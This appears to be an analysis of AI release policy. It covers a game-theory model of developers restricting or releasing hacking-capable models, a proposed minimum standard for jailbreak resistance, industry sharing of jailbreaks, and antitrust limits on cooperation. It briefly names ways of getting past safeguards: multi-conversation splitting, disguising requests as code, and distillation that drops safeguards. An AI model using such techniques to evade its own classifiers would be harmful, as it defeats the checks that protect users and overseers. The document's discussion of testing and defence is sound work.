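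Some of this catching up may come from copying. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), told Congress in June that distillation transfers a model's capabilities to another model but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The FMF's members have an interest in stopping distillation. Restricting a model leaves would-be copiers fewer accounts to work through, which is a modest further argument for restriction.

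Restricting access therefore gives others time to prepare. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation period. Four to seven months can be enough for a software company that patches quickly, but not for many open-source projects.

### Why each developer releases

Developers may still release too early even if they all understand this. Suppose developers A and B have each trained a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Each can restrict its model to vetted defenders or release it widely. The points below stand for everything a developer cares about, including income, reputation and safety.

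| A's choice | B's choice | Points for A and B | The same, if releasing costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Restrict | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Release | Restrict | 4 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Restrict | Release | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Release | Release | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

If B restricts, A gets 3 points by restricting too, but 4 by releasing, because it picks up the customers B turns away. If B releases, A gets 1 point by restricting and 2 by releasing. Releasing is worth one point more in either case, so A releases. B is in the same position and does the same. Each ends up with 2 points, when each would have had 3 if both had restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

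A penalty of 2 points for releasing reverses the choice. If B restricts, A now gets 3 by restricting and 2 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by restricting and 0 by releasing. Restricting is worth 1 point more in either case, so both developers restrict, get 3 points each, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 point would work, because without a penalty a developer gains only 1 point by releasing.

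The penalty could be a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of government contracts, but it has to be likely as well as large. Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but they may not notice if it later quietly loosens the safeguards. If they detect the change with probability q, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 2q, which exceeds the gain of 1 only if q is more than one half.

The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A restricts and B releases, leaving A with 1 point and B with 4. An American law would have roughly this effect on American developers if a Chinese company with a comparable model kept publishing its weights. The public would be little safer, and the developers that restricted access would be worse off.

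Developers can also discipline each other, because they face the same choice with every new generation of models. Suppose each restricts access until the other releases a model, after which both release in every later round. The first to release gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round, so a company that expects several more rounds does better to hold back. A joint pledge can help by giving each company reason to expect restraint from the other. The arrangement fails if a company believes the current generation will decide the race, because it then sees no later losses to avoid.

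### Whether wide release helps defenders

All of this assumes that wide release does more harm than good, which many people dispute. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than any developer has vetted. All of them can use an open-weight model as soon as it is released. AISI lists other benefits: an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and count on it not to change or disappear. Hugging Face relied on open-weight models after the July break-in, when closed models refused its requests.

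If defenders gain enough from wide release, the payoffs change. Suppose safer software and grateful customers raise each developer's payoff when both release from 2 points to 4. The dilemma disappears, because both developers do as well as they can by releasing. A penalty of 2 for releasing would then leave both worse off, since they would either release and lose 2 points each or restrict and get only 3.

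In autumn 2026, after a wave of serious flaws came to light in PHP, GitLab and other software, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* His best guess was that the disclosures had brought more people and money into patching. He read reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign of "the system working", but expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time.

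Even if he is right about the long run, that doesn't settle what a developer should do this month, because attackers can use a new model immediately, while repairs take time. Part of the dispute is therefore about how long to restrict a model before releasing it.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

In July, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards differed greatly in strength among four leading models. It published a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards at the same time.

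The Minimal Standard sets out the attacks that a frontier model should withstand. Version 1.0 has a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and a method for systematically combining them. A tester can therefore try many variations of an attack, instead of checking only whether the developer has blocked the exact prompt posted online.

FAR.AI based the requirements entirely on defences that developers already run in their own products. For example, if one company's classifier catches dangerous requests that users disguise by translating them into code, the floor could require every other company's model to withstand that trick too. A developer that falls short can't argue that the protection is impossible, though it might argue that it is expensive. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment.

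A floor built from existing practice can't require a defence that nobody has built. If a new technique defeats every model, they could all still pass. FAR.AI acknowledges that a model that meets the floor isn't necessarily secure, and plans to raise the requirements as attacks and defences develop. Failing is more informative than passing, because it means attackers can break the model with techniques that other developers already stop.

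A minimum standard of this kind also suits closed models better than open-weight ones. A company could meet the standard on its own service while also publishing the model's weights, and users who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require these minimum safeguards when they buy AI services, or use them to decide which models need closer testing. A purchasing rule would act as the penalty in the two-developer example, since a company with weak safeguards would lose public contracts. Repeated independent tests would also make it harder for developers to loosen safeguards unnoticed.

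Despite its name, the Minimal Standard isn't a technical standard, because no recognised body has adopted it. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't name any developer that has agreed to meet it, and none appears to have publicly accepted or rejected it since. Developers with strong safeguards would lose little by endorsing a minimum they already meet. Endorsement matters most from developers with weak safeguards, but they have the least reason to give it because doing so would draw attention to their weakness. A minimum could be introduced through the Frontier Model Forum's framework for rating jailbreaks. The Forum is taking public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026, so FAR.AI or anyone else could propose the addition.

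### What rivals already share

Rivals do cooperate on a narrower front. The agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from)
- threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to break into a model
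- capabilities of concern, such as a new ability to help with biological weapons, attack computer systems or act without human direction

If Google's testers find a way to get past Gemini's classifier by spreading a request over several conversations, they can send the prompts to OpenAI in confidence through the Forum, and OpenAI can check within hours whether its own model has the same weakness. Google loses little by helping, because customers rarely choose a model for its resistance to one obscure jailbreak, and it can expect similar help in return. Developers therefore have a much stronger incentive to share jailbreaks than to restrict a model.

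Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive, because a developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also shows them how far its research has progressed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes this kind of sharing from reporting an incident to a regulator. Incident reports usually go one way, from a company to an authority, after something has gone wrong. Incident response means containing the damage while it is happening. Information sharing lets companies act before an incident occurs.

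In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had exchanged information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the channel to produce guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and hacking, along with data for testing the models. These benefits are plausible, but outsiders can't measure them because the Forum didn't disclose how many jailbreaks members had exchanged, how many repairs followed or how long the repairs took.

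Membership is the larger limitation. All six members take part, but attackers can use models from companies outside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Neither they nor Moonshot belong to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It will have to decide how much to trust them, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as defenders.

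### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who talk to each other also have to stay within antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts treat some agreements, especially those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal almost regardless of the reasons. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. These rules apply to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model isn't breaking them.

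Good intentions give competitors limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do shoddy and dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition itself threatened safety and left that question to Congress.

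| What rival developers might do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks or warnings about attackers | Low | It helps each company repair its product and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Agree on how to test models | Usually low | Companies still compete, and customers can compare them more easily |
| Tell each other about unreleased models and launch dates | Higher | Each could adjust its own plans to avoid competing |
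| Agree to delay or limit releases | High | It reduces what customers can buy |
| Agree on which customers to accept or refuse | High | It resembles dividing up customers or organising a boycott |

An agreement on testing can break antitrust law if companies use it to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a maker of steel conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its own supporters to block approval of a plastic alternative. Developers that agreed on a test only their own models could pass would run a similar risk.

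For rival developers, agreeing on whom to serve is legally riskier than agreeing on how to test. If Anthropic and OpenAI adopt the same test for hacking ability, they still compete for every customer, and each decides what to do with the results. But if they agree that neither will give a certain security firm access to a restricted model, the firm can't turn to one when the other refuses, and it may lose clients to firms that have access. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tools for finding software flaws, so the firm might also be their competitor. A court would want to know whether they refused it for safety reasons or to keep out a competitor.

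It is safer for developers to share facts but make decisions separately. Anthropic could warn OpenAI that an applicant had used a stolen passport, and OpenAI could then decide for itself whether to grant access. Developers could also share verification of applicants under this approach, if each still chose its own customers.

Developers can't be sure exactly how far the law lets them cooperate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Without it, a cautious lawyer may advise an employee to withhold a warning that would have been legal to send.

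### The lawsuit over slowing down

The limits on cooperation became a practical issue on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) describes the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement to develop AI more slowly, which would give customers less for their money. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged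 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. On that view, the pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November would be lawful if Anthropic decided on it alone.

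To win, the plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than four executives' public support for the same idea. Executives often agree about what would be good for their industry without committing their companies to anything. The plaintiffs also have to show harm, which is difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that autumn. But private emails could strengthen their case, and the suit may make companies more careful even if it fails.

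Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government could mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but companies would need a "narrow waiver" from it to discuss some safety matters. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". The two may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies probably don't need a waiver to compare testing methods, but an agreement to postpone models would be hard to defend without one.

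Some senators had already sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Other lawmakers were hostile to the idea, including Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition.

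Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators, and the Trump administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging", or building barriers to keep smaller competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

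The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would protect the leading companies' position and let them spend less on keeping it. But the two-developer example shows that honest companies might want the same agreement, since each would hold back if it could be sure that the other would. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work, and a broad exemption would cover agreements made for either reason.

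Existing law may allow more cooperation than this debate suggests, according to the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. One is to describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter reduces the legal risk but doesn't stop customers from suing.

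In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the experts weighed whether such cooperation fits within existing law or regulators need to give clearer guidance. One position the Chamber put to them was that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation.

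Guidance would be enough for most of what the Forum does, and for common tests or minimum safeguards that companies can choose to adopt. It would do less for an agreement to hold back models, where developers have most reason to doubt one another. A government rule would be safer for that purpose than a private agreement, because companies that obey the same law haven't conspired, and the law could penalise a developer that refused to take part.
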